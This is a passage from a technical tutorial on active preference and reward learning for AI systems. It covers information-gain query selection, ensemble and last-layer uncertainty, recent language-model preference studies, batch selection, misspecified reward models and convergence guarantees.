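For neural networks, the common approximation is an ensemble of several reward models trained on the same answers. The learner treats each model as one draw from the belief and puts the models' predictions into the usual EIG formula. If five models give "left" probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the estimate is 0.20 bits. If all five probabilities lie between 0.78 and 0.81, the estimate is about 0.0005 bits, even if the person would choose "right".

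An ensemble is a small sample, and even five independent draws from the 49-49-2 belief would leave out reward C 90% of the time. Its members are also not real draws from the posterior. Training moves each one to a setting that fits the answers well, and they differ only because of random starting values or differences in their data. A linear reward trained with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best fit, so members trained on the same data all reach it whatever their starting values, and the ensemble shows no uncertainty.

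Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles built from a 417-million-parameter language model. They copied the pretrained model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained all the layers of each copy on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. To make the members differ more, they randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member.

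The learner chose 4,096 comparisons, each time picking from 16 random candidates the one on which the ensemble members' predictions varied most. Over five runs, neither this method nor two other selection methods were significantly more accurate than picking at random.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human answers and used it in place of the person, so that they knew the true probability of every answer. They then checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, and a correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's probabilities were well calibrated overall, meaning that they matched how often people chose each summary. An ensemble can therefore be well calibrated on average without identifying the comparisons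 it would learn from.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets fine-tuning work with few answers, but it also keeps the members from disagreeing. They suggest training several smaller pretrained models instead, and note that quality might become adequate with thousands of members if their trend continues. They tested only one task, and its comparisons may have been about equally informative, which would make random choice unusually hard to beat.

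### A belief over the last layer

Freezing the language model and learning only a small part on top takes much less computation. The frozen model turns each prompt and response into a list of numerical features, which the learner computes once and stores. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, train an ensemble of small networks on these features. Each network has a few million parameters, so training needs only one graphics processor, even when the language model is very large.

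If the part on top is linear, the model is again a weighted sum of features, except that the language model supplies the features. Let $z$ be the difference between the features of the two responses. A Laplace approximation then gives a normal belief over the weights, and the variance of the reward gap is

$$v = z^\top H^{-1} z, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

The sum runs over the comparisons answered so far, $p_s$ is the current predicted probability for each, and $\lambda$ comes from the prior. When $v$ is small, the EIG of a query with predicted probability $p$ is approximately

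$$\text{EIG} \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,v}{2\ln 2}$$

The learner favors pairs whose reward gap is uncertain and whose answer is hard to predict. When two pairs have the same variance in reward gap, a pair with one answer predicted at 95% scores about a fifth as much as a pair with both answers equally likely.

This formula links EIG to an older criterion, D-optimal design, which picks the query that most increases the determinant of $H$. Adding one query multiplies the determinant by $1 + p(1-p)v$, so when $v$ is small, both criteria rank queries in the same order.

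In this formula, the answers affect $H$ only through the factors $p_s(1-p_s)$, so a surprising answer shifts the average weights but does little to widen the belief. In the three-reward example, a surprising "left" to query 2 made the learner less certain overall and directed it toward C. A learner with a normal belief over the last layer gets almost no such warning.

### Results with language models in 2025 and 2026

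Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, trained a linear reward on frozen features from a small language model, Gemma 2. They argue that criteria like D-optimality waste questions on pairs whose order is already clear. Their learner computes a confidence interval for each pair's reward gap and picks the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|$$

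where $D(z)$ is half the width of the interval and $\hat\theta^\top z$ is the estimated gap. This is how far the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero. A wide interval entirely above zero gets a negative score, because the learner already knows which response is better.

They show in theory how many answers this can save. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, all with a reward gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap $\varepsilon$. A learner that always asks about the widest interval needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ answers, while theirs needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 20 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that is 2,000 answers against 120, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the extra answers go to deciding a near-tie, and choosing the wrong side of a near-tie adds little regret.

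In their main experiments, Zhao and Jun had the learner choose batches of 50 comparisons from a public dataset about helpful and harmless responses, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. Their method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five baselines, including random choice. D-optimal design did well early but improved little after that. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated gap, started slowly and nearly caught up.

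They also used each learned reward to pick the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and evaluated the picks with two larger reward models. The gains were largest over selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and selects those whose preferred response is still uncertain, and smaller over D-optimal design. Some of the confidence intervals included zero. Since D-optimal design is the baseline closest to EIG, these results suggest that EIG on the last layer would be a reasonable choice, though not the best for ranking every pair correctly.

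In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion. They studied online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. At each step, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares some pairs, and training makes the preferred responses more likely. The judges were other AI models, and the trained models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters.

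Their active learner first chose the prompts on which the model's own responses had the highest entropy. From those, it chose the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which DPO derives from how far training has changed the probability of each response. When the trained model was Qwen3-1.7B, active selection gave no significant advantage over random pairs in how often the judge preferred the trained model to the original. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it did worse. Each cycle of choosing queries and updating the model took about 20 times as long.

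Active selection did prevent some collapses in benchmark accuracy. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless using random pairs, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because a few runs failed badly. With active selection, the average changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The stronger models showed much smaller differences, and the win rates never improved meaningfully.

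Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, found that selection can help DPO when the learner chooses the data before training. For each prompt, they sampled several responses, used a fixed reward model to predict which of each pair people would prefer, and measured how far these predictions varied around one half. If the responses are all about equally good, the variance is near zero, and they proved that the prompt can then change the model only slightly. With human labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them.

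Unlike EIG, this score is high when one reward model assigns very different rewards to the responses, whether or not other plausible reward models do the same. It also needs a reward model that already reflects people's preferences reasonably well, which a learner starting from nothing does not have.

### Why the results differ

| Study | How it chose queries | What the answers trained | Compared with random choice |
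|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | disagreement in a fully fine-tuned ensemble | a reward model | no significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues | EIG from small networks, plus variety of prompts | a preference model on frozen features | 33% to 68% fewer answers |
| Guo and colleagues | variance under a fixed reward model | a language model, on data chosen in advance | better |
| Zhao and Jun | wide interval and small estimated gap | a linear reward on frozen features | better |
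| Oh and colleagues | entropy of responses and large reward gap | a language model, on its own new responses | no consistent gain |

The negative result from Oh and colleagues is weak evidence against EIG, because their learner did not use it. High entropy in the responses can just mean that a prompt has many good answers. By choosing large reward gaps, the learner also favoured pairs whose order it could already predict. Such pairs score low under both EIG and Zhao and Jun's method. But the preference for large gaps can't fully explain the result, since Guo and colleagues' variance score also favours them and did well. One difference is that Guo and colleagues took their gaps from an outside reward model, while Oh and colleagues took them from the model being trained.

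How much selection helps probably also depends on where the queries come from. In online DPO, the model writes new responses at every step, and Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs of these responses are already informative. A fixed dataset contains many similar pairs, which leaves more room for selection to help. The three studies with gains all selected from fixed sets of prompts or pairs.

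The studies also measured success differently. Predicting held-out preferences directly tests what the learner gained from the answers. A win rate also depends on the judge and on how training uses the answers, and can mislead. With the weakest judge, Oh and colleagues saw models win over 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

Noisy answers limit every method. Melo and colleagues report that people who label such data typically agree 60% to 75% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, 60% agreement would mean that each person picks the more popular response 72% of the time, which would limit the EIG of any comparison to 0.15 bits. At 75% agreement, the limit would be 0.40 bits. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so some can exceed these limits, but most of the uncertainty about an answer is noise that choosing better questions can't remove.

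A twentyfold increase in computing time is a serious drawback when another program judges the comparisons, but less so when an expert spends several minutes on each one. The added computation is also much smaller with frozen features, because the learner updates only a small model. None of these studies tested EIG in online DPO, and Oh and colleagues leave open what happens with models of 70 billion parameters or more.

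### Choosing a batch from one belief

Updating a large model after every answer is slow, and companies usually have many people labelling at once. The learner therefore uses one belief to choose a batch of queries and updates only after receiving all the answers. The simplest method is to choose the queries with the highest individual scores, but these are often nearly identical.

Suppose the coffee robot's pool contains many versions of query 1, all comparing a fast path with a smooth one, and a few versions of query 2. Under the 49-49-2 belief, every version of query 1 scores 0.52 bits, so a batch of five consists entirely of them. Their scores add up to 2.6 bits, although the belief has only 1.12 bits of entropy to remove. The second copy actually adds 0.21 bits to the first, the third 0.12, the fourth 0.07 and the fifth 0.04. At that point, a version of query 2 adds slightly more than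 a fifth copy. Here are the two batches, in bits:

| Batch | Joint EIG | Gain if A or B is true | Gain if C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of query 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.51 |
| Four copies of query 1, one of query 2 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 3.14 |

The two batches are almost equally informative under the learner's belief. For a user with reward C, the second is twice as informative as the first, and for other users it provides only 0.03 bits less.

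Scoring whole batches jointly would remove the redundancy, but there are too many of them. Biyik and colleagues calculate that choosing 10 queries from a shortlist of 200 means comparing about $2 \times 10^{16}$ batches. They tested several cheaper methods:

- **Medoids:** group the shortlisted queries into clusters by their feature differences, and ask the most central query from each.
- **Successive elimination:** find the two most similar queries on the shortlist, drop the one with the lower EIG, and repeat until only the batch is left.
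- **Determinantal point process:** give each possible batch a weight that rises with the scores of its queries and falls with their similarity, then build a high-weight batch one query at a time.

The simplest version of the last method gives a pair of queries with scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$ a weight of $q_1^2 q_2^2 (1 - s^2)$. Two identical queries have a similarity of 1, so their weight is zero.

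In simulations with five robot tasks and 100 random reward functions, the determinantal method learned fastest on four tasks and successive elimination on the fifth. Selecting the queries with the highest individual scores ranked last overall. The batch methods needed about 3 seconds of computation per query, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for a method that designed each query separately. That method searched over all possible trajectories instead of a fixed pool, so batching explains only part of the difference in time.

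Melo and colleagues handle redundancy by adding a second term to the EIG of each comparison. This term is high when a prompt lies in a sparse region of the language model's feature space, and it falls as the batch fills with similar prompts. The learner updates only this term while it builds the batch, which takes little computation. With the added term, the learner needed 33% fewer answers than random selection on summaries of Reddit posts and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles.

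They also blame redundancy for part of Gleave and Irving's earlier failure, but it seems less likely to be the main cause. Gleave and Irving drew a fresh random set of 16 comparisons for each choice, which already limits near-duplicates, and their own test points to poor uncertainty estimates.

Variety in a batch can also protect against a wrong belief, as the five-query example shows, but the protection depends on when the method accounts for variety. Biyik and colleagues first shortlist the 200 queries with the highest individual EIG. If the pool has more than 200 versions of query 1, query 2 is excluded before variety is considered. Even on the shortlist, query 2 has a much lower score. If it is completely dissimilar to query 1, the determinantal method selects it over a second version of query 1 only when the similarity between those versions is above 0.996. The term that Melo and colleagues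 add applies to the whole pool and does not depend on the learner's belief about the reward, so it can bring in a query that has almost no EIG under that belief. But the term measures the variety of prompts, so it can miss a query with a familiar prompt whose two responses differ in a way the learner has never asked about.

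## When none of the candidate rewards is right

The learners described so far gave the true reward some probability, even if a small sample could miss it. But the candidate set may not contain the true reward, often because the engineer never thought of a feature that matters to the person. This is one form of misspecification, meaning that no combination of candidate reward and answer model describes the person correctly. More answers then no longer lead the learner to the true reward and can make it nearly certain of a wrong one.

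### How the learner becomes certain of a wrong reward

Suppose the engineer leaves reward C out of the three-reward example and gives A and B 50% each. The user still has reward C and cares only about the stove. Query 2 would expose the mistake, but its EIG is exactly zero because A and B both give "left" a probability of 0.1, so neither answer can change the belief. When C had a probability of 2%, the query's score was low but could rise. Without C, the score stays at zero and the learner never asks the query.

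The learner instead asks query 1 every time, and the user answers at random, as in the original example. Each "left" multiplies the odds of A over B by nine, and each "right" divides them by nine. After $n$ random answers, one answer typically leads the other by about $\sqrt{n}$. After nine answers, the typical lead is three, which gives odds of $9^3$, or 729 to 1, in favour of one of the two wrong rewards.

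| Split of nine answers | Odds for the favoured reward | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 9 to 1 | 49% |
| 6 to 3 | 729 to 1 | 33% |
| 7 to 2 or more uneven | at least 59,049 to 1 | 18% |

At odds of 729 to 1, the belief has only 0.015 bits of entropy left, and the EIG of query 1 is 0.0035 bits. A learner that stops when further questions seem worthless would stop here.

If the learner continues, a run of opposite answers can bring the odds back to even and then make it just as sure of the other reward. Contradictory answers raised C's probability when C was in the candidate set, but without C they only move probability back and forth between A and B.

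Asking query 2 anyway would not correct the belief. The user would answer "left" 90% of the time, although both candidates give that answer a probability of only 10%. Someone comparing the predictions with the answers would notice the mismatch, but Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, and here both predict the answers equally badly.

### A linear learner and a quadratic reward

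Mindermann and colleagues found the same combination of confidence and error in a larger simulation. The true reward depended on products of features as well as the features themselves. Alice would have such a reward if she minded a layover more on a red-eye than on a daytime flight. With 20 features, a quadratic reward has 210 weights for squares and products and 20 linear weights.

In each query, a simulated designer set the weight of one feature while the others stayed fixed. A learner that wrongly assumed a linear reward ended with low entropy in its belief about the reward, but high regret in new environments. Its low uncertainty therefore suggested success even though the learned reward led to poor behaviour.

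A learner with quadratic candidates did much better, although its queries were still only about linear rewards. This works because each answer is evidence about which behaviour the designer prefers, and a quadratic reward can fit that preference too. An engineer can therefore widen the candidate set without asking people harder questions. In this test, however, the researchers drew the true reward from the wider set, so the set was certain to contain it.

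### When the answer model is wrong

A learner can also misjudge how people answer, even when one of its candidate rewards is right. Suppose it starts with 50% probability on each of A and B. The user's reward is A and their true $\beta$ is 1, so they answer "left" to query 1 in 90% of cases. The table compares the learner's EIG with the average gain toward A from one answer, both in bits.

| Assumed $\beta$ | EIG of query 1 | Gain toward A |
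|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.27 |

If the learner assumes half the true $\beta$, the gain falls by a fifth. If it assumes four times the true $\beta$, the gain becomes negative, so a question with an estimated gain of almost one bit lowers the log-probability of the true reward on average. Nine answers in ten raise that log-probability by nearly one bit each, but the tenth lowers it by almost 12 bits.

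Slips do further damage when another candidate reward could explain the inconsistent answers. Suppose the learner starts from the 49-49-2 belief and asks query 1 twice, and a user with reward A answers "left" once and "right" once, which happens 18% of the time. A learner with the correct $\beta$ raises the probability of C from 2% to 5%. With $\beta = 3$, the learner raises it to 79%, because it assigns slips such a low probability that it favors indifference between the two paths as the explanation.

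*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a similar asymmetry in simulations with short-sighted demonstrators, where raising the assumed $\beta$ above the true one made the inferred reward worse. The paper also separates the $\beta$ a learner uses to choose queries from the one it uses to interpret answers. The learner could choose between types of feedback, and when its default $\beta$ was too high everywhere, it needed the correct value to identify comparisons as the type to request. The value used for interpretation mattered more when the default was too high than when it was too low.

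Estimating $\beta$ from the same answers does not solve the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that answers cannot identify $\beta$ without a calibration reward function, which is one the engineer already knows. For example, the engineer could ask people to pick the faster of two paths and count their mistakes.

The survey also describes a simpler safeguard, which is to assume the same chance of error for every query. If the answer model treats one answer in ten as a coin flip, every answer has a probability of at least 5%. In the last row of the table, this change alone would raise the gain from −0.27 to 0.50 bits.

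A single $\beta$ may also be too simple. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues for varying $\beta$ with context and lowering it where cognitive biases are likely to distort people's judgement. The learner then gives less weight to answers from those contexts, but it still assumes that people tend to prefer the option with the higher true reward.

That assumption fails when people attend to only some of the features. Suppose a user with reward C often overlooks the stove when comparing paths on a screen. They answer "left" to query 2 in 90% of cases when they notice the stove and in 10% when they don't, like someone with reward A or B. If they overlook it more than half the time, most of their answers count against C, and the learner's probability that the stove matters keeps falling, even if C starts with a probability of one third. Lowering $\beta$ only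 slows this down. It would help more to tell the user which feature the question is about, as Merker and colleagues did with their explanations.

Learners can also infer too much from how someone chooses to help, such as whether they correct the robot by hand or answer a question. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) found high expected regret when a simulated robot treated that choice as deliberate but the person had not thought about it.

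### Using a wrong model twice

A learner with a wrong model misinterprets answers even if it picks its questions at random. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that an active learner also uses the model to choose its data. With enough data, a Bayesian learner with a wrong model generally settles on the candidate whose predictions come closest to the answers to the questions it has asked, so its choice of questions can change which wrong reward it learns.

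The coffee robot example shows the effect if we add a query 3 to the pool. In this query, the left path is slightly faster but passes close to the stove, while the right path is slightly smoother and stays well clear of it. The probability that the user answers "left" is 0.7 under A, 0.3 under B and 0.1 under C, the user's actual reward. Neither remaining candidate is right, but B is better for this user because it favours the safe path in situations like query 3.

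An active learner never finds this out. An answer to query 3 is as informative about A and B as an answer to query 1 would be if a quarter of the replies were flipped, so query 1 always has the higher EIG. The learner therefore asks only query 1 and is as likely to favour A as B, however long it continues. If a learner instead asks all three queries equally often, it favours B about 81% of the time after ten of each and about 95% after thirty.

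Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measured this effect in simulated choices between taking a gamble and receiving nothing for certain. Each of the 200 gambles offered a chance of a gain and a chance of a loss. The learner assumed expected utility theory, the classical account in which people weigh outcomes by their probabilities. After it had asked 100 questions, the researchers tested its predictions on all 200 gambles.

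When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, active and random selection reached the same accuracy, but active selection reached it sooner. Other simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real decisions better, with settings that no version of expected utility could reproduce. Active selection led to systematically worse predictions for these people than random selection did. The disadvantage generally grew with the mismatch, though less consistently than in the simpler regression tests.

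The regression tests show why the choice of questions matters. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the learner can only fit straight lines. The most informative places to measure a straight line are the two ends of the range. A line through the ends of this curve lies above the curve everywhere in between, and its mean squared error is 1/30. Measurements spread evenly over the range would lead to the best straight line, which has an error of 1/180, six times smaller.

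In this kind of regression, the learner's choice of measurements depends only on its assumptions. Active selection therefore does harm here even though misleading answers can't affect what the learner measures. In reward learning, the answers do affect the next question, so misinterpreting them can also influence what the learner asks.

### Splitting the error into parts

Tang and colleagues break down the error of a misspecified learner. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $\bar f$ the best candidate and $\hat f$ what the learner has inferred. Averaged over the situations in which someone will use the result, the squared error is

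$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]$$

The parts are, in order:

- **Misspecification bias:** the error of the best candidate, which no amount of data can remove.
- **Estimation bias:** the distance between what the learner inferred and the best candidate.
- **Error amplification:** the effect of the two errors pointing the same way or opposite ways.

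Suppose the best candidate predicts a value 2 units too high in some situation. If the learner's estimate is 1 unit above that prediction, its squared error is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. If the estimate is 1 unit below the prediction, its squared error is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1.

For the line through the ends of the curve, misspecification accounts for 1/180 of error and estimation for 1/36, which add up to the total of 1/30. Amplification is zero, as it always is when the candidates are the set of all straight lines and $\bar f$ is the one with the least squared error. Amplification can matter for nonlinear models.

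Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error. One factor in it is the largest ratio of a situation's frequency in use to its frequency in the training data. If a robot will spend 20% of its time near stoves but only 2% of its questions involve one, this factor is at least ten. The bound is a reason to ask representative questions, but it is too loose to predict the error after a few answers. With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, its sampling term alone exceeds the largest possible squared error until the learner has more than 100 answers.

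Their criterion, R-IDeA, multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{EIG}(Q) \times \Big(1 - \lambda\,\frac{D_{\text{after}}}{D_{\text{before}}}\Big) \times \text{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{|\hat f(Q) - g(Q)| - \tau}{\kappa}\Big)$$

The middle factor favours representative questions. $D$ measures how different the questions asked so far are from the situations of use, and the factor is larger if the new question reduces that difference. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

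The last factor is meant to find questions that counteract amplification. Since the learner doesn't know which candidate is best, it trains a second model $g$ to fit the same answers while disagreeing with the first by at least $\tau$, and favours questions on which the two differ. The constant $\kappa$ smooths the cutoff. But the learner can't tell from the size of a disagreement whether the two errors add up or cancel, so in practice the factor favours disagreement whether or not the question counteracts amplification.

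Tang and colleagues tested R-IDeA by fitting a line to a curve, locating sound sources and choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose. With misspecified models, R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three tasks. In the sound task, the error under ordinary EIG rose slightly as measurements accumulated. When the model for the curve was correct, all the methods ended with similar errors.

The experiments leave some doubt about why R-IDeA works. Amplification is zero in the line-fitting task, so R-IDeA must have done better there by reducing estimation bias. In the other two tasks, it chose the least representative questions of any method but had the lowest error. However, R-IDeA did worse than random selection when the curve was made harder to fit and representativeness was given a low weight. None of the tasks involved preferences.

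R-IDeA would not help the coffee robot either, because it multiplies the rest of its score by EIG, so query 2 still scores zero. To ask a question with zero EIG, a learner needs a selection rule that doesn't depend on EIG, such as choosing one question in four at random.

### A game against a bounded adversary

Abdulsamad and colleagues take a more cautious approach and treat the choice of experiment as a game. The experimenter decides how to choose experiments. An adversary, which they call nature, then changes the relationship between the unknown quantity and the outcomes so that the experimenter learns as little as possible. Without a limit, nature would make the outcomes unrelated to the unknown quantity, and no experiment would be informative. They therefore limit the average KL divergence between nature's model and the experimenter's.

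The solution replaces EIG with a quantity called Sibson's $\alpha$-mutual information. In the notation used here, it is

$$I_\alpha(Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\log_2 \sum_q \Big(\sum_w b(w)\,P(q \mid Q, w)^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and expresses trust in the model. As it approaches 1, the score becomes ordinary EIG, and as it approaches 0, every score falls to zero. The experimenter also updates the belief more cautiously:

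$$b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto b(w)\, P(q \mid Q, w)^\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, each answer to query 1 changes the odds between A and B by a factor of 3 instead of 9. After nine random answers, the typical odds for a wrong reward are 27 to 1 instead of 729 to 1.

This slows the growth of false confidence, but it does not lead the learner to query 2. The adversary can only reduce the information gained from an experiment, so the worst-case score is never higher than the EIG, which is zero for query 2. Even if C is back in the set at 2%, the criterion works slightly against query 2. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the worst-case score is 6% below the EIG for query 1 and 12% below it for query 2. For values of $\alpha$ near 1, the criterion penalises experiments whose information gain varies a lot, as it does for query 2.

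Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on two problems in which outcomes were noisier than the model assumed. The problems were fitting a straight line and an A/B test that divided 100 subjects between two versions of something to estimate how often each succeeds. The table gives the average error of the estimates over 10,000 simulations. The last column shows the lowest error among the values of $\alpha$ below 1 that they tried.

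| Problem | Random design, ordinary update | EIG design, ordinary update | Best worst-case design and update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.247 |
| A/B test | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.071 |

The worst-case method improved on EIG by 4% in the first problem and by about a third in the second. However, at the settings that did best in the A/B test, it put all 100 subjects in one group. The estimate for the other group then came entirely from the prior, which worked because the simulations drew the true success rates from that prior. A reward learner that relied on a poor prior in the same way could do badly.

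The paper acknowledges that worst-case designs can be too conservative and that it has no method for adjusting $\alpha$ as data arrive. Its analysis also covers only one experiment at a time, whereas a reward learner asks a series of questions.

### When a wrong model still beats random selection

Active selection can still beat random selection when the model is wrong. In the table above, ordinary EIG with the wrong noise assumption had 62% less error than random selection when fitting the line, but only 3% less in the A/B test. In both problems, however, the ordinary update was badly overconfident, and its stated ranges contained the truth much less often than they should have.

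Which part of the model is wrong probably matters most. Abdulsamad and colleagues got the noise wrong but kept the right relationship between the unknown quantity and the average outcome, so the informative experiments stayed informative. Sloman and colleagues used a wrong theory of what people value, and active selection did worse than random selection. In reward learning, a moderately wrong $\beta$ resembles the noise error, and a missing feature resembles the wrong theory.

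A missing feature can still be harmless if the person hardly cares about it. Suppose the coffee robot's user mainly wants speed but cares a little about the stove, and so picks the fast path 80% of the time in query 1. If the only candidate rewards are A and B, a learner that uses active selection needs about five questions on average to become 99% sure of A. A learner that chooses at random between queries 1 and 2 needs about ten, because query 2 cannot distinguish A from B. Both learners end up with the same slightly wrong reward.

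### What each remedy costs

The available remedies differ in what they cost and in how much they help when C is missing.

| Remedy | Main cost | Effect when C is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier answer model | more answers when the model was right | slows false confidence |
| Some representative questions | less information per question, and knowledge of where the reward will be used | can favour the better of two wrong rewards |
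| Worst-case criterion | more computation, and an extra parameter to set | slows false confidence |
| Wider candidate set | more answers per user, and someone has to think of the missing feature | can find the true reward |

A noisier answer model is the easiest change to make. If the user's reward is A and the engineer halves $\beta$ in the three-reward example, a learner choosing between A and B needs about six questions instead of four to become 99% sure of A. Sloman and colleagues found that assuming ten times the true noise removed the disadvantage of active selection in their regression tests. The improvement was almost the same when they kept the questions chosen under the lower assumed noise, so it came from how the learner used the data. Their measure of error penalises confident mistakes, so wider predictions score better even if the best guess does not change. A robot that acts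 on its best guess might therefore behave no better.

Representative questions protect against a different failure, in which the learner asks only about situations where its candidates disagree. Sloman and colleagues suggest mixing in exploratory questions. If one question in four is random, the learner can still choose the other three actively, and the random ones can come from situations that active selection would skip. To make the questions representative, the engineer has to know what situations the system will be used in, which is easier for a robot in one kitchen than for a product sold to thousands of households.

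Worst-case criteria are harder to justify for a learner that asks simple pairwise questions. Much of their benefit comes from the cautious update, which an engineer can use without changing how the learner chooses questions.

Only a wider candidate set can correct the error itself. It can be widened by adding features or products of features, as in the quadratic example, or by using a flexible model such as a Gaussian process, although Sloman and colleagues note that the parameters of a flexible model are usually harder to interpret. They suggest using a flexible model to see where a simple one fails, and then revising the simple one. Extra candidates also require asking every user more questions, as they did with a flat prior.

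A simpler version is to add a catch-all candidate that predicts a 50% chance of each answer to every question. If it replaces C and starts at 2%, query 2 has an EIG of 0.014 bits instead of zero. Suppose the user is then asked query 1 repeatedly and answers 15 times one way and 10 times the other. Without the catch-all, the learner's odds are 59,049 to 1 in favor of a wrong reward. With it, the learner gives 98% to the catch-all. But that belief doesn't show that the user cares about the stove, and someone who clicked at random would have produced the same one.

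## Deciding when the estimates can be trusted

Expected information gain (EIG) is low both when a learner has found the right reward and when it is confident in a wrong one, so an engineer needs other evidence before trusting EIG estimates. Convergence theorems describe when the learner's belief is certain to reach the true reward in the long run. But most people will answer only a few dozen questions, so the engineer also needs checks that work with so few answers.

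### When the belief reaches the truth

Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, had experiments on neurons in mind, but his results apply to any learner that always picks the query with the highest EIG. The belief ends up concentrated around the true reward if three main conditions hold:

- The prior gives some probability to the true reward or, when the weights are continuous, to every neighbourhood of it.
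- The answer model gives the correct probability of each answer under that reward.
- For every other candidate, at least one available query has different answer probabilities under that candidate and under the true reward.

Paninski also requires a bounded set of candidates and answer probabilities that change smoothly with the reward. The three-reward example meets these conditions even with the 49-49-2 belief, so the learner will eventually identify a user with reward C. If the engineer leaves C out, the first condition fails.

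Kujala (2016), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, considered Paninski's proofs incomplete and proved convergence under weaker conditions. Each query needs to have only a fixed fraction of the highest available EIG, such as a tenth, so moderate errors in the scores do not prevent convergence. The theorem holds for a prior of any shape, but it covers only rewards that the prior allows, a requirement that Simchowitz and colleagues informally call a "grain of truth".

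One of Kujala's examples, adapted here to Alice's flights, shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Suppose her overnight penalty could be anything from $0 to $100, and each query compares a red-eye with a daytime flight that costs $x$ dollars more. With $\beta = 1$, an answer is most informative when $x$ equals her penalty, and the learner's choices of $x$ converge to that value. After $n$ answers, the typical error is about $2/\sqrt{n}$ dollars, or 20 cents after 100 answers. A learner that spread its choices of $x$ evenly over the range would need at least 25 times as many answers for the same accuracy.

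The estimates also become accurate when the weights are continuous. Kujala's formula for the remaining entropy implies that, with $k$ weights, the EIG of the next answer approaches $0.72\,k/n$ bits as the number of answers $n$ grows. The gain toward the true reward, averaged over many runs, approaches the same value. With four weights and 50 answers, both are about 0.06 bits.

With a few separate candidate rewards, the two quantities do not come together in this way. Suppose A and B are the only candidates, and the learner gives odds of 81 to 1 in favour of A. Query 1 then has an EIG of 0.030 bits, but a user whose reward is A supplies only 0.0007 bits on average. Nearly all of the EIG comes from the small chance that the reward is B.

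Paninski's conditions rule out some learners that seem reasonable. In a version of one of his counterexamples, a person has two unknown limits, one for speed and one for distance. Questions below a limit get random answers. Above the limit, the person says "yes" 90% of the time for speed and 80% for distance. The best question about speed has an EIG of 0.15 bits, and the best about distance has 0.07 bits. Because the answers change abruptly at the limit, the learner can always place another question in the middle of the remaining range, so these values never fall, and the learner keeps asking about speed and never learns the distance limit.

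A smooth answer model such as Bradley-Terry avoids this problem in the long run. As a more general fix, Paninski suggests choosing some questions without regard to EIG, and doing so less often over time. *PICS* (2024), a method for designing experiments on non-linear models, relies on a similar idea. Randomly chosen starting points satisfy an assumption of its convergence proof if their number grows faster than the logarithm of the total number of trials.

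### A bound on the number of questions

Bajgar and colleagues prove an explicit bound on how many answers a learner needs, which the convergence theorems do not provide. The bound is for PAC-EIG, their criterion based on information about regret. It applies to a learner that asks an expert for demonstrations in order to find a policy whose regret is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

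1. Suppose no policy meets this condition yet. Then there is at least one state in which the learner's current action falls short of the best one by at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, with probability at least $\delta/|S|$. Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the agent values later rewards.
2. In that state, there is also a reasonable chance that the learner's action is the best one, because the learner always picks the action most likely to be best. The expert behaves differently in the two cases, so a demonstration from that state has at least a certain minimum EIG.
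3. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If every demonstration removes at least the minimum on average, the learner must meet the condition after a limited number of them.

With $|A|$ actions, the minimum in natural-log units is

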